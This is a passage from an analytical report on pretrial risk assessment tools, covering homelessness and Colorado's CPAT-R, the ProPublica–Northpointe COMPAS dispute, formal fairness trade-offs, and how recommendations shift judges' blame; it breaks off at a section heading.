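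Poverty can also add missed hearings to a defendant's record. Court staff and lawyers in Colorado told Terranova and Ward that courts often record a failure to appear when the defendant was in custody somewhere else. A person jailed in one county because they can't afford bail can therefore be recorded as missing a hearing in another. How often this happens is unclear. When the researchers asked 1,731 defendants about missed hearings in the past year that weren't their fault, 3 percent reported one, but 53 percent said they did not know.

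The CPAT-R, Terranova and Ward's replacement for the CPAT, shows that much of the effect is indirect. Officers in seven counties piloted it from November 2018 to February 2019. The pilot version dropped the phone, home ownership and housing payment items, and its only economic items were time at current residence (one point) and work or schooling (two points). Even so, homeless defendants averaged 12.5 points out of 22, and housed defendants averaged 9.2.

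The two economic items can account for at most three points of that 3.3-point gap. Among defendants who stayed out of trouble, homeless people were 75 percentage points more likely to get the residence point and 40 percentage points more likely to get the two work points, which accounts for about 1.6 points of the gap (0.75 × 1 + 0.40 × 2). By this rough estimate, half or more of the gap came from arrests, missed hearings and other parts of the record.

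Colorado's redesign removed most of the items that reflect poverty directly but added one of the main indirect ones, past missed hearings, which the original CPAT did not count. The recommended CPAT-R adds three points for any missed hearing and another three if one happened in the past year, so a single recent absence is worth six of its 20 points. A defendant who also has no job or schooling gets two more points, and the total of eight is enough for Category 2.

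### What dropping economic items does to accuracy

The PSA has no economic items, while the federal tool and those of Virginia and Ohio still have some. Comparing the tools' published AUCs would give little evidence of how those items affect accuracy, because the studies cover different places and defendants. Tests of several versions of a tool on the same people are more useful.

According to a summary of *Assessing Pretrial Risk without a Defendant Interview*, all eight tools used in more than one jurisdiction in 2012 required a defendant interview. Researchers cut the 12 factors in Kentucky's tool to seven that needed no interview, and the short version predicted both missed court dates and new arrests as well as the full one. The Arnold Foundation, which published the study, later promoted the PSA, but the result is plausible because the economic items carried few points.

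In Colorado, the interview seems to have helped a little. Terranova and Ward compared three tools on 1,486 released defendants and reported these AUCs.

| | Missed court or new arrest | Missed court | New arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CPAT | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| CPAT-R, with interview | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| CPAT-R, without interview | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Leaving out the interview lowered the AUC by 0.02 to 0.03. The interview also asked about alcohol and drugs, so economic items don't account for all of the loss. The version without an interview still predicted missed court appearances better than the original tool, which included 18 points for phones and housing.

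The strongest case for adding personal questions comes from *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment*, in which Ursino, Hamilton and Kigerl describe a tool from King County, Washington, that asks about work, education and social support. They argue that such questions make a tool less dependent on criminal history, which reflects unequal policing, and show staff what help a defendant could use. Staff scored 28,147 cases with the tool while judges were not allowed to consider the results. The researchers then scored the same defendants with the PSA and the Ohio and Virginia tools.

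At the top of the scale, the local tool's predicted rate of new arrests was 14 percentage points higher than the other tools', and its predicted rate of missed court appearances was 11 to 15 points higher. Among people of color, both rates were about 10 points higher than the other three tools' average. When predicted rates rise more steeply with the score, the tool separates high-risk from low-risk defendants more sharply.

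This doesn't show that the economic questions caused the improvement. The developers also fitted the tool to King County's own records and gave men and women different weights, either of which could improve its predictions. They were also testing their own product, and they used the same 28,147 cases to evaluate the tool and to update it. A fairer test would remove only the questions about work, education and social support.

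### The rare test by housing status

Researchers seldom check whether a tool works equally well for rich and poor defendants. The summary chart in NAPSA's list of validations has columns for gender and race but none for income, housing or neighborhood. One reason may be that courts rarely record income, although researchers could use eligibility for a public defender as a rough substitute.

Terranova and Ward tested the CPAT-R on 206 homeless and 1,060 housed defendants. Of the homeless defendants, 43 percent missed court or had a new arrest, compared with 30 percent of the housed. The AUC was 0.62 for the homeless group and 0.67 for the housed group, a difference that could be due to chance.

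The error rates differed much more. The researchers had already removed an item on prior violent arrests because of its racial effects, and they then tried removing the economic items too. The percentages in the table below are false positive and false negative rates, and the last column gives the score that separated low from high risk.

| Items removed | False positives, homeless | False positives, housed | False negatives, homeless | False negatives, housed | Cutoff |
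|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior violent arrest | 60 | 31 | 26 | 45 | 9 |
| Also time at residence | 46 | 26 | 40 | 53 | 11 |
| Also work or schooling | 32 | 21 | 51 | 63 | 11 |

With both economic items included, the tool gave a high-risk label to 60 percent of the homeless defendants who stayed out of trouble. This fell to 46 percent when the residence item was removed and the cutoff was raised by two points. Some of the improvement must come from the higher cutoff, because the item was worth only one point.

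The researchers stopped there and kept the work item. They wrote that dropping it would widen the gap in false negatives between homeless and housed defendants, but their figures show the gap narrowing slightly, from 13 percentage points to 12. The share of people who failed after receiving a low-risk label did increase in both groups. Without the work item, the tool's overall error rate fell from 44 to 40 percent for homeless defendants and stayed at 34 percent for housed defendants, so the case for keeping the item is weak.

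The researchers checked the recommended version on 500 other defendants, only 88 of whom were homeless. The gap in false positives remained, at 36 percent for homeless defendants and 15 percent for housed ones. The report also appears to have swapped the labels on the AUCs by housing status for these defendants, because the AUC labeled homeless has the narrower margin of error even though far fewer defendants were homeless.

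In October 2020 the ACLU of Colorado used the study to argue that both versions of the tool discriminate against homeless people. It wrote in a letter that the CPAT-R wrongly predicts failure nearly twice as often for homeless people as for housed people. That matches the false positive rates, since the CPAT-R labelled as high risk 60 percent of the homeless defendants who stayed out of trouble, compared with 31 percent of the housed defendants who did. But the ACLU described this as a comparison between people in the top two risk categories. Among defendants labelled high risk, 51 percent of the homeless and 57 percent of the housed stayed out of trouble, so the label was right slightly more often for homeless people.

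In response to the letter, the chief judge of the district that includes Mesa County withdrew bond guidelines that drew on the CPAT in March 2021. *Order Vacating Administrative Order 2018-01 (Bond Guidelines)* (Flynn, 2021) cites the ACLU's assertions as the reason and makes no findings of its own. Judges could still consider any information they thought appropriate. Other places went ahead with the revised tool, the CPAT-R. Adams County's slides on introducing it list housing status among the groups in the bias analysis (Adams County, 2024).

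### How judges read the same score for rich and poor defendants

A score with no economic items could still lead to unequal treatment if judges interpret it differently for poor defendants. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan tested this in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), but their experiment was about sentencing and did not directly measure pretrial release decisions.

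Researchers gave 340 judges a written description of a man convicted of a drug offense and asked them to choose probation, jail or prison. Each judge received one of four versions at random, which differed only in the man's background and whether the file included risk assessment information. The man was either a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the estimated chance, in percent, that a judge chose jail or prison.

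| | Poorer defendant | Wealthier defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8 | 59.5 |
| With risk information | 61.2 | 44.4 |

The risk information raised the poorer man's chance of incarceration by about 15 percentage points and lowered the wealthier man's by the same amount. The researchers had tentatively expected its effect not to differ by wealth. They suggest that judges saw poverty as a partial excuse for the crime until the risk information led them to see it as a sign of future crime.

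That explanation may not apply to bail hearings. Judges are not supposed to consider blame there, so poverty would do little to excuse a defendant, and a score would have less of that effect to reverse. Judges might still find "moderate risk" more worrying when the defendant is poor, but this experiment cannot show whether they do.

The effect is probably smaller in real courtrooms too. The researchers wrote a case that could reasonably have ended in either probation or incarceration, because irrelevant facts are most likely to influence a close decision. They used a single drug case with a moderate to high risk level, and the judges had only a written file.

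### Compared with money bail

Money bail depends on wealth much more directly than any of these scores do. In August 2018, a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, gun and traffic charges. McKay reports that White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial. A defendant with the same charges and bail who had $7,500 could have gone home.

People who cannot afford bail have average incomes of $11,000 to $16,000 a year, according to figures that Ursino and colleagues cite. For them, bail of $7,500 is about half to two-thirds of a year's income. Kentucky does not allow commercial bondsmen, but in a state that does, a 10 percent fee would still take roughly two to four weeks' income.

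A tool with economic items can still help poor defendants if a good score leads to release without payment. Kentucky's tool rated 90 percent of cases low or moderate risk, but before the 2011 law judges allowed release without money bail in only about a third of cases. Most defendants who needed money for release were therefore rated low or moderate risk.

Some evidence from Texas suggests that poor defendants benefited from a tool in practice. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants booked just before and just after Travis County introduced risk scores overnight. They found that release on bonds that required no money rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but neither effect lasted more than two months. These gains depended on judges changing what they ordered. An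 earlier version of the paper reported that poor defendants appeared to account for the results.

When judges use scores to set bail amounts, as they did in half the counties in the Pretrial Justice Institute's 2019 scan, poverty can both raise a defendant's score and make the resulting bail harder to pay. According to the ACLU of Colorado's letter, judges set high money bonds for people in the CPAT's top two categories. The second defendant in the Kentucky example was rated high risk partly for having no means of support, and so would be unable to pay if the judge responded by setting money bail.

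## The dispute over what makes a score fair

The dispute over whether Colorado's tool was unfair to homeless defendants was about which figures to compare, and so is the public dispute over race and COMPAS. Each side in the COMPAS dispute cited an accurate figure, but no tool could have satisfied both sides while Black and white defendants had different base rates.

### ProPublica's study of Broward County

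Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) that the scores were biased against Black people. The article began with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record, and a friend had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. Borden scored 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools. He scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for a warehouse theft.

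Reporters who already know the outcomes can always find such a pair. The age gap may also explain much of the difference in scores, because age was the strongest predictor of a high score in the reporters' analysis.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* presents the statistical evidence. The reporters obtained scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They matched names and birth dates to court records, and in a check of 400 cases, about 4 percent of the matches were wrong. They looked for a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They used 7,214 people with enough follow-up for the main comparison.

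Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted scores of 5 or higher as high risk. The table gives ProPublica's results in percent, with the first two rows calculated from its counts.

| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51 | 39 |
| Labelled high risk | 59 | 35 |
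| False positive rate | 45 | 23 |
| False negative rate | 28 | 48 |
| New arrest among those labelled high risk | 63 | 59 |
| New arrest among those labelled low risk | 35 | 29 |

Among Black defendants who were not arrested again, 45 percent had been labeled high risk, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. White defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than Black ones to have been labeled low risk. ProPublica based its charge of bias mainly on these two gaps.

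The study covers only part of what a judge considers at a bail hearing. It counted new arrests over two years regardless of when the case ended, so many of them may have come after the period that a pretrial decision covers. The reporters also did not analyze the COMPAS score for failure to appear.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered with the positive predictive values in the fifth row. Among defendants labeled high risk, the chance of a new arrest was about the same for Black defendants (63 percent) and white defendants (59 percent). A judge at a bail hearing knows the label but not whether the defendant will be arrested again, so this is the figure to use in deciding how seriously to take the label.

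The researchers Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp made a similar defense in the journal *Federal Probation* in 2016, using regression to show that COMPAS was calibrated by race. (Lowenkamp also helped build the federal PTRA.) *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) checked both claims on ProPublica's data and found them approximately right.

The small remaining differences count against ProPublica's conclusion. Black defendants had more new arrests than white defendants with the same label, whether high or low. If the score was biased in Northpointe's sense, it slightly understated Black defendants' risk of rearrest.

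The two sides were using different definitions of fairness. These are the main ones in the literature.

| Definition | What must be equal across groups | Did COMPAS meet it in Broward? |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | New-arrest rate at each score | Roughly |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | Roughly |
| Error rate balance | False positive and false negative rates | No |
| Statistical parity | Share labelled high risk | No |
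| Anti-classification | Result for two people who differ only in race | Yes, because race is not an input |

Calibration and predictive parity are closely related, but a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If most high-risk members of one group score 9 or 10 and most high-risk members of the other score 5 or 6, people labeled high-risk will reoffend at a higher rate in the first group, even though each score corresponds to the same likelihood of reoffending in both. Chouldechova sets statistical parity aside because it is hard to justify when the aim is to predict new offenses.

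### Faults in ProPublica's data and method

Raising the cut-off for high risk does not remove the racial disparity in COMPAS's errors. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely labeled high risk. Some critics thought the original cut-off was too low because it put medium scores in the high-risk group.

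Longer criminal records don't account for the whole gap either. Chouldechova looked only at people with no new arrest and found that the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. ProPublica's regression gave a similar result, with Black defendants 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score. These adjustments leave out most of the questionnaire defendants answer when they enter jail, so the remaining gap may come from those answers and isn't evidence that the formula treats two people with identical answers differently.

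Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the data also contain too many people with new arrests, because the reporters applied their two-year cut-off only to people without one. This error inflates the base rates and the positive predictive values.

The mistake has little effect on ProPublica's main finding. The false positive rate is calculated only from people who had no new arrest, so extra people with arrests cannot change it. The false negative rate would change only if those extra people had unusual scores. The mistake can affect Northpointe's preferred measure, positive predictive value, more than ProPublica's error rates. Suppose a fifth of the Black defendants with new arrests should not have been in the data and had typical scores. Removing them would lower the positive predictive value from 63 to 58 percent and leave both error rates unchanged.

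Angwin and colleagues were also too harsh in calling COMPAS "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip". They based this on the finding that 61 percent of people labelled high risk had a new arrest. If the county had assigned labels by flipping a coin, about 45 percent of the people labelled high risk would have had a new arrest, the same rate as for all defendants in the data. The 61 percent should therefore be compared with 45 percent, not 50.

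### Why both sides could not be satisfied

Chouldechova showed that the figures on the two sides are linked by a simple identity. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p would have a new arrest. The tool correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them high risk, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly labelled high risk. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who would have no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

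FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 50 percent in one group and 30 percent in the other.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Would have a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| Would have no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
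| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The high-risk label is correct 60 percent of the time in both groups, and the share of future arrests it misses is also the same in both. But the false positive rate is more than twice as high in the group with the higher base rate, because that group has more wrong labels and fewer people without a new arrest.

By the same calculation, the difference in base rates accounts for about 15 points of the 21-point gap in false positive rates in Broward. If white defendants had had the same base rate as Black defendants, with their own positive predictive value and false negative rate unchanged, their false positive rate would have been 38 percent instead of 23.

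A designer can choose which of three quantities to let differ between groups: the positive predictive value (PPV), the false positive rate or the false negative rate. Chouldechova calculated what would happen in Broward County if Black defendants had the same PPV and false positive rate as white defendants. The false negative rate for Black defendants would rise from 28 to about 70 percent, so the tool would miss most of the Black defendants who were later arrested again.

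She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the PPV differ. By the same identity, if Black defendants had the same two error rates as white defendants, their PPV would have to be 70 percent, compared with 59 percent for white defendants. Among defendants labeled low-risk, 40 percent of Black defendants would be arrested again, compared with 29 percent of white defendants. One way to get closer to this result is to set a higher cut-off for Black defendants, which means using race to assign the label.

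### The theorem for numerical scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions:

- In each group, the share of people with a new arrest at each score equals the probability that the score states.
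- People who will have a new arrest get the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not have a new arrest get the same average score in both groups.

The proof takes a few lines. Let y be the average score of people who will have a new arrest and x the average score of people who will not. If the scores are calibrated, a group's overall average must equal its base rate p, so

py + (1 − p)x = p, which gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p)

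Suppose a tool's scores are calibrated in two groups, so that in each group, for example, 20 percent of the people who score 0.2 are rearrested. Overall, 50 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second are rearrested. If the people who are rearrested have an average score of 0.6 in both groups, the people who are not rearrested have an average score of 0.40 in the first group and 0.17 in the second. Both averages can be equal across the groups only if the tool predicts perfectly, giving a score of 1 to everyone who is rearrested and 0 to everyone else.

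The theorem has two exceptions. One is perfect prediction, where everyone who will have a new arrest scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The other is when the groups have equal base rates. A tool can then meet all three conditions by giving every defendant the same score, which would be useless to a judge, though more informative scores may also meet them.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. This result holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to the PSA and to a judge who estimates risk by intuition. If a county's validation study finds that the PSA's scores are well calibrated by race and that base rates differ, average scores must differ by race among people with the same outcome.

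None of this settles which condition a court should give up. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) doubt that giving one up is as great a loss as it seems, because they think all the popular definitions are poor guides to fairness.

### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. They set the threshold by weighing the harm of detaining a person, c, against the benefit of preventing a crime, b, so a judge should detain only when the risk is at least c/b. If the benefit is twice the harm, the threshold is 50 percent.

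If holding someone in jail does more harm than one missed hearing, c/b is greater than 1, and the formula implies that no risk of a missed hearing could justify detention. The paper does not draw this conclusion.

The threshold for labelling someone high risk depends heavily on how bad each kind of error is judged to be. Chouldechova cites estimates, two of them from Pennsylvania, that failing to identify someone who reoffends is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high risk. Those ratios imply thresholds from about a 28 percent chance of reoffending down to 6 percent. A court that took the presumption of innocence seriously might set a much higher threshold.

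In this invented example, a tool knows everyone's exact risk of a new arrest, and the judge detains anyone at 50 percent or above.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 20 percent risk | 50 | 80 |
| People with a 60 percent risk | 50 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |

The judge treats everyone with the same risk alike, but the false positive rate is three times as high in Group A as in Group B. To equalize the rates, the judge could jail 20 people from Group B with a 20 percent risk, or release 33 of the 50 people in Group A with a 60 percent risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel object to both options because each treats people with the same risk differently depending on their group.

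An error rate is an average over everyone in a group, including people far above or below the threshold, so it depends on how risk is spread through the group as well as on where the judge sets the threshold. This problem is called infra-marginality.

The philosopher Brian Hedden reached a similar conclusion in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) using a hypothetical example. Everyone holds a coin with its chance of heads printed on it, and people are divided between two rooms. A predictor reads each coin and guesses heads if the chance is above one half. Nobody could complain of unfair treatment, but the error rates will differ between the rooms if they contain different mixes of coins. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates can't by themselves make a prediction unfair. He rejects every criterion he considers as a requirement of fairness except calibration within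 groups.

An obvious objection is that a defendant's record, unlike the number on a coin, partly reflects decisions by police and prosecutors. Hedden can accept this, because he locates the unfairness in how people came to have their risks, or in what a court does about them, and not in the prediction. That distinction matters to someone designing a tool, though it is little comfort to a defendant.

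Biased arrest records are a bigger problem for a single threshold than the coin example suggests. In the earlier example of unequal policing, Black and white defendants with the same score had the same arrest rate, but more of the white defendants committed an offense. A single threshold would therefore be stricter for Black defendants, who would reach it at a lower rate of actual offending. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this can happen and suggest predicting violent arrests, which they think are less distorted. Equalizing error rates wouldn't reliably fix the problem, because researchers calculate those rates from the same arrest records.

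A uniform threshold is also based on the assumption that detention is equally harmful whoever is jailed. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow for the possibility that jailing Black defendants does more damage, perhaps because their communities have already lost many people to prison. If so, the formula gives Black defendants a higher threshold. That threshold would come from an argument about harm that a court could examine, and it would equalize the error rates only by coincidence.

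### The case for equal error rates

The argument for equal error rates starts with the people harmed by wrong labels. If a Broward County judge had detained everyone ProPublica counted as high risk, Black defendants who would not have been rearrested would have been 1.9 times as likely to go to jail as white defendants who would not have been rearrested. Chouldechova proved that when a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the racial gap in average penalties among people who would not be rearrested equals that added penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates.

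This argument depends on what happens to people labelled high risk. If they get a ride to court instead of being jailed, a higher false positive rate means more help for people who didn't need it. The group with the higher false negative rate then bears the burden, because its members miss out on help they needed.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives a different reason for attending to errors. She argues that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness is mostly about what the judge should do. A court has to weigh jailing someone needlessly against releasing someone who will offend, and the ratio of false positives to false negatives suggests how it weighs them. In Broward there were 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, a ratio of about 3 to 2. Among white defendants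 there were 349 and 461, a ratio of about 3 to 4. On their face, the figures suggest more willingness to risk a needless detention when the defendant is Black.

In the invented example, the judge applied exactly the same standard to both groups, yet Group A has 20 false positives and 10 false negatives, while Group B has 8 and 16. Unequal ratios can therefore mislead as a sign of unfairness. This is consistent with Hellman's claim, because she treats an unequal ratio only as a reason to suspect unfairness and look further.

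Error rates also depend on whom the police arrest. If police arrested another 100 people from Group A with a 20 percent risk, the judge would release them all and 80 would not be arrested again. Group A's false positive rate would fall from 33 to 14 percent, though nobody already in the group would be better off. Policing a group heavily for minor offenses could therefore make a tool look fairer to that group.

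Hellman and the defenders of a single threshold agree that better prediction is one remedy. Hellman argues that greater accuracy would reduce the unfairness she describes. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves, within a margin, that a more accurate tool departs less from single-threshold fairness. Better prediction is useful in principle, but courts have used pretrial tools for decades, and the tools' AUCs remain mostly between 0.6 and 0.7.

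### What calibration can hide

A practical argument for calibration is that it removes a reason for judges to read the same score differently by race. If a score of 5 meant a 40 percent risk for one racial group and a 25 percent risk for another, a judge who knew this would have reason to treat a 5 as more serious in the first group.

Calibration is a weak safeguard on its own. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare it with redlining, the illegal practice in which banks refused loans to whole neighborhoods. Suppose a tool scores defendants only by where they live. In one neighborhood 40 percent of defendants are arrested again, and in another 20 percent are. Within each neighborhood the rates are the same for Black and white defendants, so the tool is calibrated by race. But if the threshold for detention is 30 percent, a man from the first neighborhood with a clean record will go to jail because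 of his address. If most Black defendants live in that neighborhood, the rule will fall mainly on them.

The remedy for redlining is to use the individual facts that the tool left out, which can include facts many people would rather exclude, such as sex. Among Broward defendants with a COMPAS score of 7, fewer than half of women had a new arrest, compared with more than 60 percent of men. Women with a 7 were about as risky as men with a 5. A tool that ignores sex can therefore lead a judge to jail a woman and release a more dangerous man. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward didn't use it.

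Corbett-Davies and Goel apply the same reasoning to race in principle, since they want the most accurate estimate even if it requires using a protected trait. Using race is legally harder, but Hellman argues that the law permits more use of it than designers assume, at least when a tool uses race only to decide which other facts to count.

### Equal treatment for the same potential

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's measure for New York, described earlier, compares defendants who would behave the same way if released. It resembles error rate balance but also includes defendants whom judges jailed, so it avoids the selective labels problem that affects ordinary error rates.

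The measure is intuitively appealing. If two people would both come to court and stay out of trouble, it seems wrong for one to be more likely to go to jail because other people of that person's race tend to have longer records. The second and third conditions in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem express the same idea.

But no judge knows a defendant's potential at the hearing. In the invented example, with Group B in the place of white defendants, Arnold and colleagues' formula gives a gap of 26 percentage points in Group B's favor, even though the judge had perfect information about risk and used it the same way for everyone.

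Defenders of the measure can reply that discrimination law often applies regardless of what a decision-maker knew. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring a high school diploma for promotion because it excluded many Black workers and had little to do with job performance. The employer's motive didn't matter. On this view, a county should have to justify using a fact that counts against Black defendants who would have behaved just as well as white ones.

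That case also shows the limit of the reply, because the diploma rule was illegal for the very reason that it predicted job performance so poorly. If a prior conviction helps predict new arrests, a county has at least a partial justification for using it. The measure is most useful for finding facts that add a lot to the racial gap but little to accuracy. A county could drop those facts under almost any definition of fairness.

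### Whether prediction is the problem

Sandra Mayson, a legal scholar, argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that the problem is prediction itself. Any forecast projects the past forward, so if past arrests are racially unequal, the forecast will be too. Removing race from the inputs doesn't change this. Adjusting the outputs until the groups match makes the forecast less informative about the outcome it is meant to predict. Returning to judges' intuition only hides the problem, since judges also predict from criminal records.

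Mayson proposes changing how courts respond to risk. A high score could lead to help with transport, housing or treatment, and a racial gap in scores would then mean more support for Black defendants. The proposal is weakest for defendants who pose a serious danger that support would not prevent. Courts would still have to choose between releasing and detaining them, so the dispute over thresholds would remain.

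Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, argues that if unequal false positive rates are troubling, they call into question every use of risk to restrict liberty, not just the use of statistical tools (quoted in Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*).

### Do models like COMPAS amplify bias?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai claim that models like COMPAS amplify the racial bias in the data they learn from, and that making such models fairer need not make them worse at predicting crime.

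To test for amplification, the researchers took 60,789 COMPAS scores from records ProPublica had collected. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score. The researchers then trained a logistic regression to predict whether each score was high or low. In its predictions, Black people were 2.66 times as likely as others to have a high score. The researchers concluded that about 79 percent of the bias in the output came from the data and 21 percent from the model.

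But these records can't show what COMPAS learned in training. They are scores that the finished product gave to people in Broward, mostly in 2013 and 2014, although Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call them the COMPAS training dataset. Northpointe had already published a study of the product's accuracy in 2009. The new regression learned to imitate COMPAS, so the study compares COMPAS with an imitation of it. To find out whether COMPAS amplified a bias, researchers would need the outcomes its developers trained it on and the resulting formula, which is a trade secret. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that they tested common models rather than COMPAS itself, but they still infer that COMPAS probably amplifies bias at least as much.

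The increase from 2.07 to 2.66 may also be an artifact of the model turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers. If the 20 and 60 percent in Groups A and B represent the chance that COMPAS rated each person high risk, COMPAS would have rated 40 people in Group A and 28 in Group B high risk, a ratio of 1.4. A model that predicts "high" whenever that chance is above one half would pick 50 people in Group A and 20 in Group B, a ratio of 2.5.

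That effect is real even if it isn't bias in the model, and ProPublica's outcome data show it more clearly. In Broward, Black defendants were 1.3 times as likely as white defendants to be arrested again but 1.7 times as likely to be labeled high-risk. A county that turns scores into labels can widen a racial gap in this way even if the scores contain no error, which is a reason to show judges the probabilities.

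Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also estimate that being Black raises a defendant's COMPAS score by 12 to 19 percent, other things being equal. They say these estimates control for criminal history, but their list of variables contains no measure of it. The list does include a recommended supervision level, which probably depends on the score itself. Chouldechova's adjusted figure is better evidence of an unexplained gap because she accounted for prior offenses.

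### Does fairness cost accuracy?

For their second claim, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained models under two fairness rules. One required the model to label equal shares of Black and other people high risk, and the other required equal error rates for both groups. They compared each model with a standard one and checked the labels of 1,244 people against new arrests. These totals combine their figures for Black and other defendants.

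| | Standard model | Equal shares | Standard model, second test | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 300 | 23 | 431 | 219 |
| Labelled high risk, no new arrest | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Labelled low risk, new arrest | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
| Correct labels | 74% | 66% | 77% | 76% |

The model with equal shares achieved them by labelling 98 percent of people low risk. It was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for labelling everyone low risk, so a court would learn almost nothing from it.

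The researchers reply that the model lost accuracy in predicting arrests, while courts care about crime. If police arrest Black people too readily, a model that predicts fewer arrests of Black people may be closer to the truth about offending. This reasoning is sound, but it holds only if the correction is about as large as the bias, and the researchers concede that the correction could be too large. Excessive arrests of Black people also can't explain the whole loss of accuracy, because 47 of the 190 additional people with a low-risk label and a new arrest were not Black.

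The model with equal error rates is more promising. Its share of correct labels fell by less than one percentage point, and the number of people wrongly labelled high risk fell from 141 to 39, while the number labelled low risk who had a new arrest rose by about as much. But among people with no new arrest, 7.5 percent of Black defendants were still labelled high risk, compared with 2.7 percent of others. These error rates probably remained unequal because the researchers had equalized errors in predicting COMPAS scores, not arrests.

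This model also labelled only half as many people high risk as the standard one. A county could get a similar drop in wrongful labels without a fairness rule by raising the cut-off for everyone. A better test would hold the number of high-risk labels fixed and measure how much the rule reduces accuracy. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's corrected formula for New York, described earlier, is stronger evidence that a fairness rule can reduce accuracy only slightly.

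## How judges respond to scores and recommendations

A judge at a bail hearing may receive a risk score, a recommended decision or both. A score helps the judge predict whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. A recommendation suggests what to decide, and it can also change who takes the blame if the decision turns out badly. Courts usually introduce the two together, so most studies can't separate their effects. Kentucky is an exception, because its judges could already learn defendants' risk levels when the legislature added a recommendation tied to those levels in June 2011.

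### Prediction and blame

Albright explains the difference with a model of a judge who wants to avoid criticism. If the judge releases a defendant without money bail and the defendant then misses court or is arrested, the decision looks like a mistake. If the judge demands money and the defendant can't pay, nobody can prove that jail was unnecessary. The model assumes that the public never blames a judge for being too lenient after demanding money. In simplified notation, the judge demands money when

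m × B > d × J

Here m is the chance of misconduct, B is the blame for releasing someone who commits it, d is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and J is the burden on the judge of jailing someone.

Suppose m is 20 percent, d is 50 percent, B is 3 and J is 1. The left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.5, so the judge demands money. Now suppose the legislature recommends release for defendants like this one. The judge can point to the legislature if something goes wrong, so B falls to 2. The left side falls to 0.4, which is below 0.5, so the judge releases the defendant even though the predicted risk is still 20 percent.

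Some judges have openly used this kind of cover. Albright cites a report that New York City judges, after the state's bail reform, routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Going against a tool can expose officials to blame. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal after a defendant given low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

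Kentucky's 2011 law recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. Under the model, if recommendations only inform predictions, the law should not have changed judges' decisions, because judges already had the risk levels. If recommendations shift blame, judges should have become more lenient with low-risk and moderate-risk defendants only.

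### Just below and just above Kentucky's high-risk line

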